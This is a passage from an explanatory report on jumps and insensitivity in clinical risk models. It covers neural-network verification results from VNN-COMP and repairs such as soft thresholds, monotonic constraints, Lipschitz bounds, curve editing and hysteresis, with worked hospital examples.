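Most proofs treat a network's numbers as exact, but computers round them. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the same counterexample sometimes broke a property on one type of hardware but not on another. The organisers therefore scored the competition twice, first with no tolerance and then accepting counterexamples that missed by up to a millionth. Accepting more counterexamples showed more supposed proofs to be wrong, and the number of incorrect results rose from 62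 to 495, mostly because of one tool that relies on sampling and doesn't claim to give strict proofs.

For 2026, the organisers ran every counterexample in one fixed software environment and required its inputs to satisfy the problem's conditions exactly. A tool still got full points if the output missed by up to 0.0001, but such a near miss no longer counted as evidence against another tool's proof. Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that this makes borderline results repeatable but does not establish which answer is right.

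Developers can avoid most of this trouble by proving slightly more than they need. If a proof shows that a score stays at least 0.001 below the alert threshold, a rounding error of 0.000001 can't trigger an alert. A tree's comparisons have no such margin, because a reading can fall exactly on a threshold. A threshold of 3.3 becomes 3.29999995 when stored with about seven significant digits. A patient's reading of 3.3, stored more precisely, then counts as above the threshold instead of equal to it, so the tree sends the patient to a different leaf from the one in the proof.

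Verifiers can also contain ordinary programming errors. The 2026 competition organisers recorded one incorrect result for α,β-CROWN and 94 for NeuralSAT, although these figures include missing counterexamples. They recorded none for Vibecheck, which came second and whose developers wrote it in two months with an AI coding assistant. That record is reassuring, but it comes from testing, which can miss errors. A longer-term goal of the competition is for every tool to produce a proof that a separate, simpler program can check.

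### What the proof is about

A verifier works on the numbers that reach the model. If the proof assumes creatinine in mg/dL, it doesn't cover a record where the software has passed on 309 µmol/L unconverted. Developers can sometimes solve this by including the encoding in the formula. In one competition problem about power grids, the network includes the equations for electrical flow, so the verifier covers them too. A hospital could treat unit conversion, binning and fill-in values the same way.

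This is much harder for text. The competition includes a small classifier of medical questions, meant as a safety filter for chatbots. A separate language model first turns each sentence into a list of numbers, which developers reduce to 30 numbers. To define the inputs for a proof, they generate rewordings of a sentence, convert each one into 30 numbers in the same way, and draw the smallest box that contains the resulting points. The verifier then checks whether the classifier gives every point in the box the same label. But the box may miss rewordings that nobody generated, and it may include sentences with a different meaning.

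The property's definition of distance also has to account for eGFR changing with creatinine, as in a sweep, or the verifier may report a counterexample that no patient could match. A single tolerance for all the rescaled inputs may be too strict for one lab test and too loose for another.

The hospital can prove that no two near patients fall on opposite sides of a band around the alert threshold. For an alert at 15%, it could rule out pairs in which one patient's predicted risk is below 13.5% and the other's is above 16.7%, a gap of 0.25 log-odds. It can't prove that near patients always get the same decision, because any system that gives both answers must switch somewhere. Patients inside the band still need the second test or nurse's review described earlier.

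### Large language models

Most properties of this kind still cannot be proved for large language models. One set of problems in the 2026 competition covers only transformers, the type of network behind most language models. Its two networks classify small images and have at most 76,000 adjustable numbers each. Their developers deliberately gave them only two or three layers and replaced one standard component with a simpler one. A language model with 8 billion adjustable numbers, which is small by current standards, is about 100,000 times as large. Some of the competition's image-generating networks also contain transformers and are bigger than the two classifiers, but none of them has more than 68 million adjustable numbers. Researchers are working on the problem, and Ladner and colleagues cite a 2026 paper, *ZonoGPT*, on extending bounds to large GPT models.

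Size is one obstacle to a proof. Another is that a proof needs a precise definition of which texts mean the same thing and which answers count as the same advice, and nobody has a formula for either.

A hospital can still test every case when there are few enough of them. If a note has ten phrases and each has three approved wordings, there are 59,049 versions. Running the model on all of them establishes what it recommends for each one, provided that repeated runs give identical answers. With 20 phrases there are about 3.5 billion versions, and the hospital can again test only a sample.

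## How can harmful jumps be removed without making a model insensitive?

The simplest way to remove jumps is to make a model respond less to its inputs, but a model that responds too little will miss patients who are getting worse. Models trained in the usual way often do this already. *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions* (Pias, Afrose and colleagues, 2025) reports that models for predicting death in hospital missed 66% of the injuries in artificial patients built with dangerous readings.

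### Patients who get worse while the score stays low

Pias and colleagues trained mortality models on two sets of intensive care records, with 21,139 cases from MIMIC-III and 30,681 from eICU, which covers many hospitals. Each model received 48 hours of data. The models included logistic regression, tree ensembles, a transformer and two LSTMs. One of these, the channel-wise LSTM, processes each vital sign separately before combining them.

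The researchers built test cases from the records of five real patients who had survived and had healthy readings. They set one, two or six vital signs to new levels and held them there for all 48 hours. For another 12 cases, a program changed healthy records in whichever direction raised the model's error fastest, which made the vital signs worsen over time. There were 177,507 cases in total. The researchers labelled a case a death if a vital sign stayed at a critical level. A model recognised such a case if it predicted a risk above its alert threshold, such as 22%.

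| Critical cases recognised | Logistic regression | LSTM | Channel-wise LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| One abnormal vital sign | 37.7% | 37.8% | 22.4% |
| Several abnormal vital signs | 6.2% | 45.7% | 69.3% |
| One worsening vital sign (9 cases) | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Three worsening vital signs (3 cases) | 2 | 3 | 0 |

Logistic regression predicted a lower risk for cases with all six vital signs dangerously high than for the healthy patients those cases were derived from. The transformer responded better than the LSTM to single abnormal readings but still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

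An insensitive model can still have jumps in its predictions. One set of tests varied the Glasgow Coma Scale, which scores eye, verbal and motor responses. For a patient with normal eye and verbal responses but no motor response (a score of 1), the channel-wise LSTM predicted a 1% risk of death. When the motor score improved to 3, the predicted risk rose to 58%.

Pias and colleagues also tried to fix the training data by adding artificial cases similar to the recorded deaths, or by giving each recorded death more weight. Neither approach helped much, because few of the recorded deaths had extreme readings to learn from.

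The 66% doesn't mean that these models would miss two thirds of dying patients. Doctors reviewed only 18 of the cases, and the researchers labelled the rest using published ranges. Many real patients with one critical reading survive, so a predicted risk below 22% may sometimes be correct. Some test cases were also impossible, such as tumours of up to 986 mm in a parallel test of breast cancer models. But no labelling problem explains why a model would predict a lower risk for six dangerous readings than for six healthy ones.

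### How much response is enough

Pias and colleagues warn that lowering a model's Lipschitz constant could make it even less sensitive to changes in a patient's condition. They didn't test this, but an example shows how it can happen. Suppose a patient breathes 16 times a minute and has a predicted risk of 2%, and clinicians want an alert to trigger at 22% by the time the rate reaches 40. The log-odds must rise from −3.89 to −1.27, which is about 0.11 for each additional breath per minute. A model with a lower Lipschitz constant than that can't reach 22% in time, however well it is trained.

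The stability requirement limits how much the score can rise. If nurses' counts are accurate to within two breaths and an error of that size may change the score by at most 0.25, the score can rise by up to 12 × 0.25 = 3.0 over the 24 breaths, which is enough. If the counts are accurate only to within three breaths, the score can rise by at most 8 × 0.25 = 2.0, and no model using this input alone can be both stable and sensitive enough.

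The hospital then has to count more accurately, use other inputs or lower the alert threshold. An alert at 12% needs a rise of only 1.90. But a lower threshold means accepting more false positives. *Utility of pre‐operative haemoglobin concentration to guide peri‐operative blood tests* expresses this tradeoff as the number of false positives a clinician will accept for each true one. The number comes from the odds of the threshold, which give 78/22, or 3.5, for an alert at 22% and 88/12, or 7.3, at 12%.

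Every repair needs a response test as well as a stability test. Clinicians choose realistic courses of deterioration, such as a rising respiratory rate with falling oxygen, and testers apply them to recent patients' records. The model passes if it sends an alert by an agreed point in nearly all of these cases. A model that predicts the same risk for everyone would fail.

### Soft thresholds

A soft threshold spreads a step over a range of values. The logistic gate that Deng and colleagues use, described earlier, has a maximum slope of $a/4$, where $a$ sets the steepness. For a step of 0.6 log-odds, the maximum slope is $0.6a/4$, or 1.2 log-odds per mg/dL when $a = 8$. A difference of 0.2 mg/dL in creatinine then changes the score by at most 0.24, just within the hospital's limit of 0.25. At readings of 3.49 and 3.51, the predicted risks are 15.3% and 15.6%, compared with 11.9% and 19.8% with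 the hard threshold.

Removing the jump can harm patients just above the old threshold because it lowers their predicted risk. At 3.6 mg/dL, the prediction drops from 19.8% to 17.0%. If the hospital sent alerts at 18%, patients with readings from 3.5 to 3.68 mg/dL would no longer trigger one.

A soft threshold can also become sharp during training. Deng and colleagues' training procedure tries multiplying $a$ by 0.8, 1.2, 2 or 3 and keeps a change that improves predictions on held-out training data. If the records contain an abrupt change caused by treatment, the gate can become steep enough to reproduce it. Developers who want a gradual change have to set an upper limit on $a$.

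*Automatic Construction of Clinical Scoring Systems with LLM Agents* (2026) defends hard thresholds as easy to use at the bedside and robust to moderate measurement noise. That robustness holds only for patients far from the threshold. With a cut-off of 30 breaths a minute, an error of two breaths doesn't matter at 20 but can change the result at 29. The exact position of a cut-off may also have little medical meaning. *Do Optimal Prognostic Thresholds in Continuous Physiological Variables Really Exist?* concludes that published cut-offs often just mark the middle of the group of patients studied.

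### Monotonic constraints

A monotonic constraint prevents predicted risk from falling as a chosen input rises. In a tree ensemble, the algorithm rejects any split that would give the higher values a lower prediction and keeps later splits from reversing that order. *On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (2025) cites similar methods for neural networks.

*Fixing a Model That Learned Worse Cancer Means Lower Risk* (Abbas, Thomas and colleagues, 2026) applies constraints to a model that predicts whether bladder cancer will return. Among the 435 patients in the British trial that supplied the data, the cancer returned in 45.1% of those with the least advanced stage but 28.4% of those at the next stage, probably because sicker patients got stronger treatment. The researchers tested a boosted tree model by making one input worse for each patient and keeping the others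 fixed. Raising the tumour stage lowered the predicted risk in 74.3% of these tests. Adding carcinoma in situ, an aggressive flat tumour in the bladder lining, lowered it in 90.2%.

Constraining seven inputs removed all these reversals. The AUROC was 0.723 with the constraints and 0.718 without them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the constrained model barely responded to stage or carcinoma in situ, which ranked as the two least important of its 18 inputs. Abbas and colleagues consider a missing effect safer than a reversed one, which is reasonable, but a flat response passes their test even if the true risk rises with the input. For stage, a flat response might be correct here, since they cite evidence that under some modern treatment, stage predicts progression and death rather than recurrence.

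Constraints can also fail if another input carries the same information. Abbas and colleagues left out combined scores that include stage or carcinoma in situ, because using them could have let the model bypass the constraints. A constraint on direction, like a test of direction, also leaves upward jumps in place.

*What's the Price of Monotonicity?* (2025), a study of models that predict loan defaults, found that constraints in the wrong direction often reduced performance at least ten times as much as constraints in the right one. For some measurements, no single direction is right. In the two examples below, the constraint requires risk to stay level or rise with the measurement. The creatinine figures are from the earlier example of strict adherence to a treatment threshold, with equal numbers of patients at each level. The sodium figures are invented and assume no treatment effect, with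 100, 200 and 1,000 patients at the three lowest levels.

| Measurement | Risk in the records | Risk after the constraint | Risk without treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creatinine 2.5 | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Creatinine 3.0 | 12% | 11.5% | 12% |
| Creatinine 3.49 | 14% | 11.5% | 14% |
| Creatinine 4.0 | 10% | 11.5% | 16% |
| Creatinine 4.5 | 10% | 11.5% | 18% |
| Sodium 125 | 20% | 9.8% | 20% |
| Sodium 130 | 14% | 9.8% | 14% |
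| Sodium 140 | 8% | 9.8% | 8% |
| Sodium 150 | 14% | 14% | 14% |
| Sodium 155 | 20% | 20% | 20% |

For creatinine, the constraint removes the misleading drop above 3.5, but it can't recover the untreated risk, which the records don't contain. A patient at 4.5 gets an estimate of 11.5% instead of 18%. For sodium, the constraint creates a new error. It averages patients who have dangerously low levels with the many healthy patients at 140, so a patient at 125 has a predicted risk of 9.8% instead of 20% and wouldn't trigger an alert at 15%.

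Developers can avoid the sodium error by requiring risk to fall as sodium increases to 140 and rise as it increases further. Creatinine may need a two-part constraint too, since a very low level can also be a warning sign.

### Slope penalties and Lipschitz-bounded networks

A slope penalty discourages a neural network from changing quickly. During training, the developer adds the average squared slope to the prediction error, multiplied by a weight $\lambda$:

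$$\text{error} + \lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[f'(x)^2\big]$$

The penalty flattens useful responses along with harmful ones. When a straight line is fitted by squared error to an input with variance $V$, the penalty multiplies its slope by $V/(V+\lambda)$. If $\lambda$ equals $V$, a slope of 0.5 log-odds per mg/dL becomes 0.25. When the creatinine of a patient with a 5% risk rises from 1 to 5 mg/dL, the predicted risk should reach 28%, but with the penalty it reaches only 12.5%. Similarly, the estimated reward of the sepsis model described earlier fell after the developers penalised large dose changes.

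Penalizing steep slopes doesn't guarantee removing every harmful jump. Training usually measures the slope only at or near recorded patients, so a steep region with few patients can remain. The penalty has no effect on tree ensembles, because their slope is zero everywhere except at the jumps.

A Lipschitz-bounded network guarantees a limit on its slope. After each training step, software scales down the weights of any layer whose norm is too large, so that the product of the layers' norms never exceeds a chosen constant. Because that product can overestimate the true slope, the network may end up flatter than necessary. For example, lowering the bound from 2 to 1 for the earlier ReLU network that computes $x$ would halve its output, reducing its true slope from 1 to 0.5.

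A single limit for all inputs also works poorly for clinical data. A limit strict enough for a rough count of breaths may prevent the network from responding to a dangerous rise in potassium, which laboratories measure precisely. Developers should scale each input by its own measurement error before setting the limit, then run the response test.

### Editing a curve by hand

Doctors can correct a suspicious curve in a GAM without retraining the model. *Interpretability, Then What?* describes GAM Changer, a tool that lets them flatten part of a curve, replace it with a straight line or make it rise steadily. The tool immediately shows the effect on accuracy and keeps a record of every edit.

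A physician used it to edit a model that predicts which children will receive treatment for sepsis, trained on data from 26,564 patients. The temperature curve had an unexplained peak near 96°F, so the physician replaced it with a straight line from 95 to 96.5°F. The physician also flattened a dip between 103 and 104°F, which might have reflected delayed treatment and could have made feverish children look healthier than they were.

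For fast breathing, the physician removed only the places where risk fell as breathing got faster. Risk was level across a range of moderately raised rates, which are common in children with asthma or bronchiolitis who don't have sepsis. A straight line would have erased that useful plateau.

Editing a model can remove a harmful jump with very little loss of accuracy. In a pneumonia model, predicted risk dropped sharply after age 100, and the team raised it to the level of slightly younger patients. The edit affected 28 of the 5,000 patients in the sample and changed two correct predictions of survival to predictions of death, which lowered accuracy by 0.0004. A bad edit to such a rare group would also barely change overall accuracy, so checking overall accuracy would hardly reveal it.

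The team also set the asthma term in the pneumonia model to zero. This edit is cautious, because asthma may actually raise the risk. Related terms can still make the model underestimate risk. By Lengerich and colleagues' figures, the model would predict a 7.4% risk for an average patient with both asthma and chronic lung disease. Removing the asthma term raises the prediction to 9.1%, which is still too low for admission if the threshold is 10%, because the chronic lung disease term also lowers the estimate.

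Seven data scientists who tried GAM Changer on a loan model liked it but disagreed about when to edit. One thought it was more objective to retrain the model until it learned the expected pattern. Another worried that people could add any relationship they wanted. Five thought a surprising part of one curve made sense, but two of them changed it anyway. An edited model therefore needs a written reason for each change and a test on cases that weren't used to choose the edits.

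### Rate limits, separate thresholds and repeat tests

Developers can also leave the score unchanged and change how the system acts on it. A rate limit caps how far an output can move from its previous value. Suppose a patient's predicted risk rises from 5% to 50% within an hour, but the limit allows only 0.5 log-odds an hour. The displayed risk would be 8.0% after one hour, 12.5% after two and 19.1% after three, so an alert at 15% would come more than two hours late. Applying the limit only to falling scores avoids this delay. For drug doses, however, limiting changes in either direction can be dangerous, because a patient in shock may need a large increase at once. A rate limit also doesn't prevent two similar patients from getting different scores, since it only restricts how each patient's score changes over time.

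Hysteresis means using one threshold to switch an alert on and a lower one to switch it off. In the earlier example, an alert at a creatinine of 3.5 mg/dL kept switching on and off for a patient whose true level stayed at 3.5. If the alert stays on until a reading falls below 3.0, ordinary variation will end it on fewer than one day in 150. The first alert still comes as early as before, but alerts last too long. A patient who improves to 3.2 has about a one in eight chance each day of a reading below 3.0, so the alert would continue for about eight days on average. Two patients at 3.2 can also have different alert statuses because their past readings differ.

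Fewer unnecessary alarms could help staff respond to the rest. *MEWS++*, which describes a model for predicting deterioration in hospital patients, cites evidence that staff respond more slowly as the number of alarms that need no action increases. This evidence supports reducing such alarms, but it doesn't show that hysteresis improves patients' outcomes.

Near a threshold, a system can also abstain and ask for a doctor's review or a repeat measurement. *A new method for determining physician decision thresholds using empiric, uncertain recommendations* gives a useful rule: doctors should probably not order a test that can't move a patient's risk across the treatment threshold. With the creatinine step model, a repeat test makes sense at 3.49 but not at 2.0.

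How much a repeat measurement helps depends on whether it uses a new blood sample. At 3.5 mg/dL, laboratory error has a standard deviation of about 0.1 mg/dL and the patient's own fluctuation about 0.15 mg/dL. Testing the same sample twice and averaging the results reduces the combined standard deviation by only 8%. Averaging results from two samples taken at different times reduces it by 29% if the patient's fluctuations at those times are independent, but the patient has to wait. Neither method helps if the model is wrong, because the model will give the same wrong estimate more consistently.

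Abstaining can also help with the missed deterioration that Pias and colleagues found. They suggest applying medical rules first, so that patients in obvious danger trigger an alert whatever the model predicts. They also suggest detecting patients unlike those in the training data and referring them to a clinician. Rules take a lot of work to write, especially for measurements that change over time, and an overly strict detector would refer too many patients. A rule that sends an alert below eight breaths a minute adds another jump, but it can't cancel an alert from the model, so the only errors it can add are false alarms.

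### Does stability have to cost accuracy?

The bladder cancer constraints and the pneumonia edits cost almost no accuracy, but a mathematical result suggests that stability can be much harder to achieve. Bastounis, Hansen and Vlačić (2021), in *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI*, prove that for some classification problems, accurate and stable networks exist but training a network of fixed size can't find them. The theorem concerns ReLU networks and inputs scaled from 0 to 1. Once there are enough data points for the size of the network, three things hold with high probability:

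- Some network of that size classifies all the training and validation data correctly.
- For every network of that size, a tiny change to at most two inputs makes it wrong on at least a chosen number of those data points.
- A network of a different size is correct on all the data points and in a small region around each one.

More data or training on deliberately altered examples can't make a network stable if its size stays fixed. According to Bastounis and colleagues, a successful network relies on a feature that correlates with the right answer in the data but changes under tiny disturbances. They conclude that the size of a stable network has to depend on the data.

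The theorem provides only limited evidence about hospital models. It applies to a specially constructed family of problems, and the amount of data it requires grows quickly with the network's size. Ignoring an unspecified constant, two hidden layers of 20 units require about 9,000 data points, while three layers of 1,000 units require about $3 \times 10^{13}$. The better network is also guaranteed to be stable only within an extremely small region. With 1,000 training points, 90% confidence and the constant set to 1, the region's radius is $10^{-16}$, far below the precision of any blood test.

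A network needs roughly as many parameters as there are data points to fit noisy data more closely than the noise justifies. Bubeck and Sellke proved in 2021 that to do so smoothly, it needs roughly that number multiplied by the number of inputs. For 10,000 patients and 20 inputs, a smooth fit needs about 200,000 parameters instead of 10,000. A clinical model shouldn't fit its data that closely, because patients with identical readings can have different outcomes.

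Smoothing a jump makes predictions worse if the risk really changes there. If the jump is a treatment artefact, removing it may also lower accuracy on past records, because those records contain the artefact, but it may still improve decisions about whom to treat. Developers therefore can't judge every repair by its AUROC on old data.

### Matching the repair to the cause

| Cause | Typical sign | First repair to try | Main risk to check |
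|---|---|---|---|
| Encoding | Jump at a bin edge, fill-in value or change of units | Keep the original measurement, mark missing values, or use a continuous encoding for times and rotations | The new encoding merges patients who need different care |
| Model | Jump moves or disappears when developers refit the model | More data, a smoother model, soft thresholds or a slope limit | Real deterioration no longer triggers an alert |
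| Data | Jump appears in most refits and matches a change in treatment | Edit the curve or add a constraint, after clinical review | A U-shaped risk becomes flat, or a related input keeps the error |
| Threshold | Score changes gradually but the action switches | Hysteresis, a repeat test or a doctor's review | Delay, extra work and alerts that last too long |

The hospital in the earlier test plan shows why the diagnosis matters. The jump in its step model came from the training data or the encoding, and recent patients had a risk of about 16% on both sides of it. Adding hysteresis would still leave patients just below 3.5 without an alert if they had never been above it. Rounding creatinine differently would help only if a bin edge had caused the jump.

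If the encoding is sound, the hospital should retrain the model on recent patients or correct the curve around 3.5, so that similar patients on either side of that value have a predicted risk of about 16% and trigger the 15% alert. It should then repeat the stability tests and check that the score still rises in patients whose kidneys are failing. Hysteresis may still be useful afterward for patients whose actual risk is close to 15%.
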